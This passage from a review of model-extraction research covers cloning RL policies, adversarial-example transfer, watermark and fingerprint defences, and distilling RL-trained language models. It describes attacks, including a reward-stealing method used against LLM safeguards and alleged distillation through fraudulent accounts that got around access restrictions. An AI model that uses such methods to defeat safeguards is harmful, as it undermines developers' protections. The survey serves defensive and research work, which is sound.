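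Gross and colleagues compared the clones using a verification program that follows a policy from the starting state through every state it can reach. The program records the policy's action in each state and the probability of each next state. This is more thorough than running sample episodes because it also covers rare events. Of the 100 clones, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. The other 18 sometimes or always failed, even though they learned from the same complete set of records.

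Gross and colleagues then tested whether five clones with identical behaviour could complete more jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of finishing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clone 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Clone 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clone 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| Clone 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
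| Majority vote of the five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimal policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With five jobs, neither the success rate nor a comparison of actions could distinguish these clones, but with seven, two of them always failed and one always succeeded. The state includes the number of jobs completed, which in the longer task rises beyond the values in the training data. The two clones probably failed because their training had not determined what they should do in those states.

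A thief who uses a stolen policy in slightly different conditions runs the same risk. A copied driving policy might match its target in every recorded situation but behave differently on a type of road missing from the recordings. Sajid and colleagues' guarantee covers all possible states, so it would rule out large differences of this kind, but their method works only for very small networks.

An attacker who can't measure return could partly compensate by training several clones and taking the action that most of them choose. In the taxi task with seven jobs, this majority vote always succeeded, while a clone picked at random from the five succeeded 42% of the time. With eight jobs the vote always failed, so it offers only limited protection. Disagreement among the clones would still be a useful sign that the current state is unlike the training data.

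### Inputs designed to mislead the copy

Another test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network act differently. Calculating them normally requires the network's weights. An attacker knows the copy's weights, so they can design a change that misleads the copy and try it on the target. If the target also changes its action, the example has transferred. A high rate of transfer suggests that small changes to the input affect the two policies in similar ways, which neither the return nor agreement on ordinary states can show.

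Behzadan and Hsu and Chen and colleagues both used the fast gradient sign method:

s_adv = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ L(s, a))

Here L is a loss that measures how poorly the network's output fits the action a. The gradient ∇ₛ L shows whether to raise or lower each input to increase the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign for each input and moves every input by the same small amount, ε. Behzadan and Hsu set ε to 0.01 in CartPole, which changes the pole's angle by about half a degree.

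They counted how often these changes altered the target's action, averaging over 100 episodes of 500 steps:

| Target | Copy trained on 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.30 | 78.19 | 175.11 |
| A2C | 21.58 | 151.47 | 156.44 |
| PPO | 74.71 | 112.96 | 173.94 |

More observations led to more successful transfers for every target. The increase was greatest for DQN, from less than 1% of steps to 35%. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that a copy trained on more observations is closer to its target, so more of the changes transfer.

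Another possible explanation is that the better copies produced more changes to try. Behzadan and Hsu tried a change on the target only if it had already misled the copy, and they do not report how often that happened. If the weakest DQN copy produced 10 such changes per episode and 3 misled the target, the success rate was 30%. If the best copy produced 500 and 175 misled the target, the rate was 35%. The number of successes would then have risen more than fiftyfold while the rate hardly changed. Reporting the number of attempts would show whether this explanation is right.

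The results also lack a comparison with an unrelated policy. When the pole is well balanced, a good policy often switches between left and right, so a small change to the state may alter the action that almost any good policy chooses. Adversarial examples from an independently trained CartPole policy might therefore have transferred nearly as well. If the A2C and PPO targets sampled their actions, some of the changes in action could also be due to chance.

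Behzadan and Hsu averaged over 100 episodes, which gives precise results for the copies they tested, but they appear to have trained only one copy for each target and number of observations. One unusually poor DQN copy could therefore explain the difference between 3 transfers for DQN and 75 for PPO with 1,000 observations.

A successful transfer did not necessarily make the target fail. Behzadan and Hsu probably recorded the target's wrong pushes without applying them, because an episode could hardly have lasted 500 steps if the target had carried out 175 wrong pushes. Their other attack could end an episode by tampering with only seven or eight steps.

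### Same family or same policy

Chen and colleagues tested the transfer of adversarial examples in Pong with policies from all five algorithm families. They generated 1,000 examples from each policy the attacker controlled and averaged the results over three repetitions. Examples from a copy trained with the target's algorithm succeeded more often than those from policies trained with other algorithms. PPO targets were generally harder to mislead.

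The successful policies had imitated the target and used its algorithm. The comparison policies had done neither, because they were shadow models that Chen and colleagues had trained from scratch with other algorithms. The experiment can't show which of these two differences improved the transfer, so it can't confirm their argument that a copy should use the target's algorithm.

Researchers could separate the effects by also testing copies trained with a different algorithm from the target's and shadow models trained with the target's algorithm. If the shadow models did as well as the copies, imitation would be unnecessary for this attack. Chen and colleagues already had 50 shadow models for each algorithm, so they could have added that group with little extra work.

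This omission matters more because of how the paper explains its results. It argues that adversarial examples transfer more easily between policies from the same family because those policies have similar gradients. If so, a shadow model from the right family might work just as well as a copy. But in the paper's CartPole fidelity test, shadow models from the target's own family behaved quite differently from the target. Both findings could be correct, since the tasks and measurements differ, but the CartPole result gives some reason to doubt the explanation.

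An attacker can mislead a policy without having copied it. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks, both with full access to the target policy and with a substitute policy instead. In the Atari game Breakout, every attack that used a substitute reduced the targets' scores by about two-thirds or more, and full access reduced them further. The substitute doesn't need to use the target's algorithm. The paper gives the example of a DQN substitute for an unknown PPO target.

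*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attack policies that use camera images without training a substitute policy. The attack learns to estimate the target's return when its images are altered, and it uses a learned model of the environment to reduce the number of real trials. The attacker still has to query the target during training. In simulated control tasks, the attack reduced the targets' returns more than the comparison methods did, including some that had full access to the target.

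Transfer therefore shows that a copy is useful for attacking its target, but it is weak evidence of how closely the two policies agree. The transfer rate would be evidence of copying only if it were clearly higher than the rate for independently trained policies with a similar return. Comparing against such policies would improve every test in this field, but among the main experiments only Chen and colleagues' fidelity test does so.

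| Test | What a good result can show | What it cannot show | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | The copy performs the task about as well as the target in the tested conditions | That the copy acts like the target, or that it will do well in other conditions | An environment and its rewards |
| Agreement in the same states | The copy makes similar choices there; a comparison with independently trained policies can show that imitation is the reason | That the remaining disagreements are harmless, or that the policies agree in other states | The target's action in each state, many times over if it samples |
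| Verification of all reachable states | Two deterministic policies behave identically throughout the task | That they will still agree if the task changes | An exact model of the task and access to both policies |
| Transfer of adversarial examples | The copy helps an attacker find inputs that mislead the target | That the policies agree closely, or that an unrelated policy would work less well | The copy's weights and a way to alter what the target observes |

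## Defences against copying and proof of ownership

The owner of a policy can make it harder to copy, or prepare a way to recognise copies afterwards. How well a defence works depends on the kind of theft. A thief who steals the weights file may disguise the network by retraining it a little (fine-tuning) or deleting its weakest connections (pruning), whereas one who imitates the policy trains a new network from random weights. Researchers have tested some of the methods below only against theft of the weights file.

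### Choosing at random among good actions

In the paper that introduced their extraction attack, Behzadan and Hsu also sketch a defence called constrained randomisation of policy. In each state, the program chooses at random among the actions whose value is at most Ω_max below that of the best action. The owner sets Ω_max.

Suppose a vehicle can steer left, go straight or steer right, with values of 60, 63 and 64, and the owner tolerates a loss of up to 2 (Ω_max). Going straight loses 1 point compared with steering right, and steering left loses 4, so the program should choose between right and straight. The printed algorithm has the inequality reversed and allows actions that lose *at least* Ω_max, so it would choose between right and left.

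Even the corrected rule limits only the loss from a single choice. The value of going straight is correct only if the policy acts as well as possible afterwards, but the defended policy keeps choosing at random, so the losses add up. In the example, they average 0.5 points per step. If every state were like this one, the owner would lose 100 points over a 200-step episode. The method also needs a value for every action, which a DQN provides but A2C and PPO policies usually do not.

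Behzadan and Hsu proposed constrained randomisation as a concept, and Piazza and Behzadan tested it in 2021. Behzadan and Hsu say that analysing it would require a model of how a copy's accuracy depends on the number of observations. Imitation theory gives some reason to expect little protection. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, random actions make a policy much harder to copy only when they strongly affect the return, and constrained randomisation allows only choices that have little effect. A clone that learned to go straight half the time and right half the time would get the same return as the owner's randomised policy. The defence would be more useful against an attacker who wants to predict the next action, since no copy could do so reliably.

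### Two experts and a confused clone

Zhan and colleagues try to design the randomness so that it hurts the copier more than the owner. They train two policies together, which they call experts. At the start of each episode, the owner picks one expert at random and uses it until the end. The recordings do not show which expert was in control, so a clone learns a mixture of the two:

clone's π(a | s) = Σ p(c | s) · π_c(a | s)

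Here π_c is the policy of expert c, and p(c | s) is the probability that expert c was in control when the recording shows state s. Training maximises the experts' return minus β times the clone's return, with β = 0.6 in the paper's illustrated example. If one expert goes round an obstacle clockwise and the other anticlockwise, both soon arrive, but a clone that switches between them at every step could wander back and forth.

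On the 10 × 10 grid, the experts needed 15.27 steps on average, while their clone needed 45.18 even after training on a million recorded steps. An optimal policy needs 9, so the defence made the owner's policy take about 70% more steps than necessary.

The clone's result is hard to reconcile with the way cloning works. With enough recordings, a clone chooses directions in each cell in the same proportions as the experts did. It therefore visits each cell as often as they did and takes the same number of steps on average. The only exception comes from episodes that reached the 100-step limit, because the recordings do not show how they would have ended. Since the experts averaged 15.27 steps, at most 15% of their episodes can have reached the limit. Even if the clone took another 100 steps in each of these, its average would be about 30.5.

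The training method may explain the difference. To estimate the clone's return during training, the program chooses randomly between the two experts in every state, apparently with equal probability. In real recordings, the expert that spends more time in a state contributes more of the steps recorded there. If the clone in the final test also gave both experts equal weight, the experiment overstates the protection.

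The expert never changes during an episode, so an attacker who records whole episodes could also get around the defence by sorting them into two groups and cloning one. GAIL is another option, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it because it requires practice in the environment, which they considered potentially costly.

### Random answers to impossible queries

Zhuang and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack, which searches for realistic inputs by looking for those on which the target is hardest to imitate. The owner records the lowest and highest value of each input during training. If a query falls outside these limits, the program replies with a uniformly random action. Refusing to answer would be worse because it would show the attacker where the limits are.

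The random replies mislead the search by making the impossible states the hardest to imitate, since no clone can learn to predict random replies. A query with many inputs is also likely to break at least one limit. If each of Hopper's 11 inputs independently has a 95% chance of being within its limits, all 11 are within them only 57% of the time, so 43% of the replies are random.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the defence with 50 million queries per robot. The last two columns show how much the distance between the estimated and real state distributions changed during the search.

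| Robot | Return ratio, no defence | Return ratio, with defence | Change in distance, no defence | Change in distance, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% | −83% | +6% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% | −83% | +7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% | −75% | +9% |

With the defence, the search ended slightly further from the real states than it began. The copies did about as badly as copies trained without queries.

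The policy answers legitimate users as before as long as their states stay within the limits. On a physical robot, however, a collision could push a joint further than it ever moved in training, and the robot would then respond with random movements just when it needed careful control. The owner could avoid this by applying the rule only to queries that arrive over a network and not to readings from the robot's own sensors.

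Zhuang and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by measuring how much the replies vary. The target policies are deterministic, so the simplest check is to send every query twice. A valid query gets the same action both times, while two random replies will almost never match. The attacker could discard queries whose two replies differ and continue the search, using twice as many queries.

The paper suggests that the owner could map each impossible query to a point within the limits and return the action for that point. If the program picks a new point each time, the replies still vary, and an attacker can still expose them by sending the same query twice. The attacker will also notice if every impossible query is mapped to the same point, because very different states will all produce one action. Assigning each query its own fixed point would avoid both problems. Zhuang and colleagues did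 not test any of these variants.

The defence has no effect on an attacker who watches the policy in normal operation, where all the states are valid and the recorded actions are genuine. It also does little against an attacker who knows roughly what the inputs look like and can clone the policy without a search. Zhuang and colleagues therefore warn owners not to reveal the distribution of their inputs.

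### Monitoring and secrecy

Chen and colleagues propose three defences but leave them all for future work. One is to make the target's actions more random, as in constrained randomisation. They acknowledge that the owner would have to balance security against usability.

Their second idea is to look for patterns of queries that distinguish a copier from an ordinary user. Researchers have built such detectors for classifiers, but Chen and colleagues explain in the same paper that copying is difficult to detect for reinforcement learning policies, because their attacker runs the target in ordinary states and records what it does, just as a customer might. Someone who films a robot in a public place sends no queries. Monitoring has a better chance against an attacker like the one in Zhuang and colleagues, who sends millions of queries, many of them for physically impossible states. An attacker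 using DAgger would be harder to spot, because the queries come from states that the copy reaches, which are physically possible and become more ordinary as the copy improves.

Another common way to protect classifiers is to hide or distort their confidence scores. This doesn't help with policies, because the attacks in the main papers use only the action the policy chooses.

The third idea, a secret training algorithm, would defeat Chen and colleagues' classifier. They argue that it would also prevent accurate imitation, but an imitator can copy a policy without using the target's training algorithm, as Bastani and colleagues' decision trees show. A secret algorithm would therefore probably protect the training method better than the policy.

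### Watermarks in states that never occur

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into a policy in order to recognise it later. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build theirs from states that cannot occur in the real task. For CartPole, they invented four trigger states with the cart at −5 or 5 and the pole at −25 or 25 degrees, well beyond the limits at which an episode ends, and arranged them in a loop:

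| Trigger state | Cart position | Pole angle | Correct push | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | Right | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 25° | Left | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −25° | Right | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25° | Left | 1 |

Each correct push adds a point, and a wrong push subtracts a point and ends the episode. During training, a DQN played one episode of this second task after every ten episodes of CartPole. To test a suspect policy, the owner runs it in the trigger states and counts the points.

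The watermarked DQN scored the maximum of 500 both in CartPole and in the loop. Ordinary DQN, A2C and PPO policies also scored 500 in CartPole but only between 1.4 and 2.8 in the loop. The watermark therefore did not reduce the policy's return in CartPole, though it required extra training.

Because the loop is short, false accusations are more likely than they appear from these scores. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in a given state, so it can go round the loop indefinitely if it makes the correct choice in each of the four states. If each choice were a coin toss, one unrelated policy in 16 would get a perfect score. With 20 trigger states, the chance would be about one in a million. Behzadan and Hsu recognise that longer and more complex sequences are safer but take more training.

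The watermark's designers intended it for cases where the policy itself is stolen, not imitated, and they did not test any method of removing it. Chen and colleagues later tested it against imitation by training three watermarked policies with each of A2C, PPO and DQN in CartPole and copying them with their extraction attack. For all three algorithms, the copies earned the same return as their targets in the normal task but failed in the trigger states.

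The copies lost the watermark because it exists only in states that never occur during imitation. The cart is never at position 5 in the target's recordings, and the copy never gets there when it practises, so it doesn't learn to favour one push over the other in those states. Because the policy doesn't normally visit these states, the watermark is harmless to the owner, but a copier can easily lose it, even without knowing it is there.

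The watermark also suited the DQN targets better than the A2C and PPO targets, which sample their actions, because sampling can produce a wrong push and a single one ends the loop. An owner could reduce this problem by turning off sampling during the check, but a thief who controls the suspect policy might not allow it.

Recent robot watermarks, including those in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* and in Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper, have not solved the problem of imitation either.

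### Marks that a copier would record

A watermark can survive imitation only if it appears in the behaviour that the copier records. *DAWN* (2019) describes such a watermark for classifiers offered through an online service. Each customer gets a separate watermark, which grows as they send more queries, and the owner later checks the suspected copy for it.

An owner could mark a policy by making it take an unusual but harmless action in a few ordinary states. A CartPole policy might push the "wrong" way in a narrow range of positions and recover on the next step. Someone copying the policy would record these pushes along with its other actions. But a clone might fail to learn such rare exceptions, and a copy trained partly on rewards, as in DQfD, could learn to correct them. The owner would also need actions odd enough to identify the policy without reducing its return much.

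*Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), by Chen and several others who wrote the extraction paper, uses a sequence of states from the normal environment as its watermark, according to Tekgul and Asokan's *FLARE* (2023). The states are chosen so that the marked behaviour does no damage. The verifier compares the action probabilities of the original and the suspect in those states. To embed the mark, the owner has to change both the training process and the reward function. A copy is more likely to learn behaviour in such states than in impossible ones, but Tekgul and Asokan mention no test against imitation.

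### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies a policy by a peculiarity it already has, so the owner doesn't need to change how the policy is trained. Tekgul and Asokan use masks as fingerprints. A mask is a small, fixed pattern that makes the policy choose wrong actions when the verifier adds it to every image the policy receives. Their method searches for masks that mislead the owner's policy in most states without making independently trained policies take the same actions.

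To check whether a suspect policy is stolen, the verifier applies a mask to the game images for 40 consecutive steps and gives the same altered images to the original policy. If the two policies choose the same action in at least half of the steps, that mask counts as a vote for "stolen". For example, a suspect that agrees with the original in 34 of 40 steps has an action agreement of 0.85, which is enough for a vote. The verifier repeats this with ten masks and takes the majority.

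Tekgul and Asokan tested the method on six target policies, trained with A2C, DQN and PPO in *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Exact copies had an agreement close to 1, and a majority vote identified none of the 30 independent policies as copies. The masks disrupt the suspect's play during the check. On a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the return from always choosing the worst action), the average loss was 0.02 in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 0.22 in *Pong*.

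They then assumed that a thief had obtained the network itself and fine-tuned it for 200 episodes. The table shows the thief's loss of return on the same scale.

| Stolen policy | Thief's loss of return | Action agreement | Votes for "stolen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, A2C | 0 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| *Pong*, DQN | 0 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| *Pong*, PPO | 0 | 0.88 | 9 of 10 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, A2C | 0 | 0.62 | 6 of 10 |
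| *Ms. Pac-Man*, DQN | 0.87 | 0.16 | 2 of 10 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | 0.51 | 0.25 | 3 of 10 |

The fingerprint failed to identify the last two policies, but Tekgul and Asokan still count the method as robust there because fine-tuning had ruined the thief's return. They treat any loss of 0.4 or more this way. The *Ms. Pac-Man* PPO policy exactly met this threshold, losing 0.40 after 100 episodes of fine-tuning, and received no votes. It is also odd that fine-tuning did so much damage with the learning rate cut to a hundredth. A thief with better settings might keep more of the return, so these cases are weak evidence of robustness.

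Pruning followed by fine-tuning gave similar results. In *Pong*, the fingerprint still identified the A2C, PPO and DQN policies after the thief had removed half of their connections. The A2C and PPO policies lost no return at that level, while the DQN policy's return fell by 0.8.

Adversarial training was more effective for the thief, although Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey lists it among the main ways to protect policies against manipulated inputs. After Tekgul and Asokan retrained the stolen *Pong* DQN to resist small changes to its images, it played as well as before and received no votes. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the best retrained policy played better than the original but still received six votes. An owner can respond by adversarially training the policy before taking its fingerprints. With this defence, the stolen *Pong* policy still received at least eight votes after the thief repeated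 the training.

None of these tests involved imitation, which Tekgul and Asokan excluded from their study. They did try to reproduce Chen and colleagues' extraction attack but "were unable to obtain good stolen policies". They suggest that the attack may have worked in the original paper because its tasks were simpler. They give no details of the attempt, so their failure is only weak evidence against the attack, but it adds to the doubt about whether the method works on tasks harder than CartPole.

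Whether a fingerprint would survive imitation is an open question. A fine-tuned policy starts with the target's weights, so it can inherit the target's weaknesses. An imitation starts with random weights and learns only from recordings of the target, which do not include its mistakes on masked images. Tekgul and Asokan are somewhat encouraged by Chen and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer between a copy and its target, but that experiment could not separate the effect of imitation from that of a shared training algorithm.

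Researchers could test this by cloning the six Atari policies and checking the clones with the same masks. Rusu and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should be able to make good clones in *Pong*, at least if they have the target policy.

### Who had the policy first

Even a reliable match shows only that two policies are related. A thief could generate fingerprints for the stolen policy and accuse the real owner of copying. Tekgul and Asokan deal with this through registration, as does *DAWN*. In *DAWN*, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model on a time-stamped public record. The commitment can be a hash, a short code that is calculated from the model but does not reveal its contents. In a dispute, a trusted judge tests the suspected copy for the registered watermark, using only the copy's ordinary answers.

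Registration doesn't stop someone from falsely claiming that an independent policy is a copy. Tekgul and Asokan simulated a dishonest accuser who made masks without checking that they failed on other policies. With masks of the permitted strength, the average agreement stayed below 0.5 for all but one of the falsely accused policies. The exception was a PPO policy in *Pong*, where agreement was 0.56 and rose to 0.78 with masks ten times as strong.

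A judge can guard against such claims by limiting the strength of the masks and testing them on other PPO policies for the same game. In the simulation, the accuser's masks also produced an average agreement of 0.56 with independent policies, which would have exposed the claim as false. The judge must find or train these comparison policies, which is easy for *Pong* but could be expensive for an industrial robot.

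## Copying language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and some accuse competitors of copying these models on a large scale. As with control policies, anyone copying such a model must choose whether to rely on imitation alone or add reinforcement learning.

### A policy that writes text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The network gives every possible token a probability, the program samples one and adds it to the text, and the longer text is the next state. An episode ends when the response is complete.

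The model usually receives its reward at the end of a response. For open-ended requests, the reward can be a score from a second network trained to predict which of two responses people or another model would prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program can determine the reward by checking the final answer or running the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek on its model R1, describes both kinds of reward.

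DeepSeek used GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO. For each question, the model writes 16 responses. The advantage of each response is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. An early version, R1-Zero, was trained by this method alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

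To copy such a model, the attacker collects its responses to many prompts and trains another language model on them. This is distillation, with the target as teacher and the copy as student, as in Rusu and colleagues' Atari experiments. The student minimises the log loss over the teacher's tokens:

loss = −Σ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yⱼ is the teacher's j-th token. This is behavioural cloning, because the states come from the teacher's text and the teacher's next token is the correct output. *SODA* (2026) describes this method as the dominant approach when the copier can see only text. It has cloning's usual weakness, which is that the student trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own text after training.

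One advantage of copying a language model rather than a robot's policy is that nobody has to build a simulator when the task is to answer a question, because the next state is just the old text plus one token.

### How much of the score imitation recovers

DeepSeek trained a student from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 of R1's responses, using no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without R1's responses.

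| Test | R1 (teacher) | Student trained by imitation | Same model trained by reinforcement learning | Student's score as a share of R1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 91% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 87% |

Imitation therefore recovered about nine-tenths of the teacher's score, and it did better than reinforcement learning on every test. But these shares are not adjusted for guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the student's share from 87% to 80%.

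The choice of test matters even more for small students. One with 1.5 billion parameters reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% on AIME. The starting model also matters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on all the mathematics and science tests except MATH-500 and GPQA, where it scored slightly higher.

DeepSeek owned both the teacher model, R1, and its recorded outputs. It could choose the prompts, discard poor responses and include all of R1's reasoning, so the results show what imitation can achieve under favourable conditions rather than what an attacker would achieve.

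Later evidence on imitation versus reinforcement learning is mixed. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's average scores, 71.55 for imitation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning, with those from a similar experiment by Mistral, where the scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still presents DeepSeek's finding without challenging it.

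Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They trained several small models on the same mathematics questions with each method, and reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in all but one case.

Differences in teacher strength probably explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's teacher was far larger than its students. In most of Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned by reinforcement learning, so its responses contained less beyond what a student could discover by practising. An attacker who targets a leading commercial model is in a situation closer to DeepSeek's but lacks DeepSeek's control over the data.

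### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

A copier can also distill a model and then train the copy by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this second step could substantially improve its distilled models, but leaves the testing to others. Javaheri and colleagues tried it on models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that the combination beat either method alone.

They explain the benefit with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. Distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt less than reinforcement learning did, but it raised pass@k more when k was large. The student has to spread its probability over the teacher's various approaches to keep its log loss low, including some approaches it would otherwise almost never use. Reinforcement learning then makes the ones that work more likely.

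Imitation before reinforcement learning helps because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct response in a group of 16. If imitation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%.

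These students learned partly from checked answers, much as DQfD copies learn partly from task rewards, so their final scores don't measure how much they learned from the teacher. The control students, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored lower, so the teacher's responses contributed something.

The extra training can also undo a defence. In antidistillation sampling, the owner alters the teacher's responses so that students learn badly from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested versions that cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%. Both made the student worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. A stronger version did lasting damage to the student but cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

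All these experiments used mathematics problems and small models. Reinforcement learning with checked answers would be harder to apply to tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check whether a response is right.

### Learning from the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, as in DAgger, the student produces the text and the teacher gives feedback on it. The standard form needs the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text, according to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). An outsider who receives only text needs a substitute for these probabilities, such as a discriminator or written scores from the teacher.

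In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator, so their method closely resembles GAIL. The student first clones the teacher for one pass over the data. The discriminator then learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and the student learns by policy gradient to raise its own score. The method consistently outperformed cloning. A 14-billion-parameter student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts.

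GPT-4o, another language model, scored the student's answers about as highly as the teacher's, but this doesn't show that the student could solve equally hard problems. The discriminator also makes training less predictable, because the rewards it gives depend on which of the student's responses it has learned from. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proposes keeping some comparisons from one update to the next to make the rewards more stable.

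### LoRD and the case against likelihood training

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that cloning is badly suited to models whose final training used reinforcement learning. Such training makes good responses more probable relative to bad ones, whereas cloning only makes the recorded response more probable. In their alternative, LoRD, the student writes pairs of responses, and the target's response is used to decide which of the two to reinforce.

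They trained Llama3-8B to imitate GPT-3.5-turbo, using 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The translation scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the PIQA scores are accuracy. The last two columns show what share of the original gap between Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo each method closed.

| Task | Student before copying | After cloning | After LoRD | Target | Gap closed by cloning | Gap closed by LoRD |
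|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 | 67% | 69% |
| German to English | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 | 70% | 72% |
| Finnish to English | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 | 53% | 66% |
| PIQA | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 67% | 79% |

LoRD scored higher on all four tasks, but its lead in Czech and German is smaller than the variation between training runs. On summarisation, Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference. They also copied the target's responses to unsafe prompts and measured how offensive the students' answers were. LoRD did better than cloning on eight of ten measures. On one of the other two, profanity in the SafeRLHF dataset, cloning reduced the score from 2.80 to 1.66, while LoRD left it almost unchanged at 2.84.

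The theory also supports a weaker claim than the argument about mismatched training suggests. Liang and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that cloning and LoRD ideally lead to the same policy if the attacker has enough samples, so the claimed advantage is that LoRD needs fewer queries. To support this, they calculate the number of queries cloning would need to cover every possible response, which grows exponentially with response length. But no learner needs to see every possible text, and their own clones closed more than half the gap with 16 queries.

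The argument resembles Chen and colleagues' claim that a copy needs the target's training algorithm, and the experiments don't prove that claim either. Javaheri and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues all compare cloning with some use of reinforcement learning, but none reports copying the same target with several reinforcement learning algorithms to see whether the target's own works best.

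### Recovering the reward

A copier might want the reward function rather than the policy. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, try to recover the reward that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. They start from a standard result about models trained to earn a high reward R without moving too far from an earlier version of themselves, the base model. The best policy for that goal is:

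π_aligned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here y is a complete response, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model is equally likely to give two responses, and the aligned model gives the first nine times as often as the second, then the first response's reward is higher by β · log 9, or about 2.2β. Z(x) is unknown, but it cancels out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so the formula gives only these differences.

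Qian and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They recorded how a Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded to harmful requests, then trained a small proxy reward on these responses. The proxy gave high scores to safe responses and low scores to harmful ones. They then used it against the safeguards of other models, and it was effective on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

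All of this evidence is indirect, because they did not compare the proxy with the reward that trained the model. The proxy also works on models from three companies, which counts against the idea that it copied one model's particular reward. It has probably captured a general difference between harmful and harmless text, which the attacker could perhaps have learned from other data.

The proxy's effect also depended on the type of training. Recovering it from a model trained with checkable rewards lowered the effect on one benchmark from 3.64 to 2.26 for a Llama model but raised it from 1.89 to 2.09 for a Qwen model. The paper attributes the drop to the sparser signal in such rewards, but this does not fit the increase for Qwen.

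### What developers allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek in 2025. According to Just Security, the company later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Javaheri and colleagues write that the 2025 allegations were "later rebutted" and then resurfaced.

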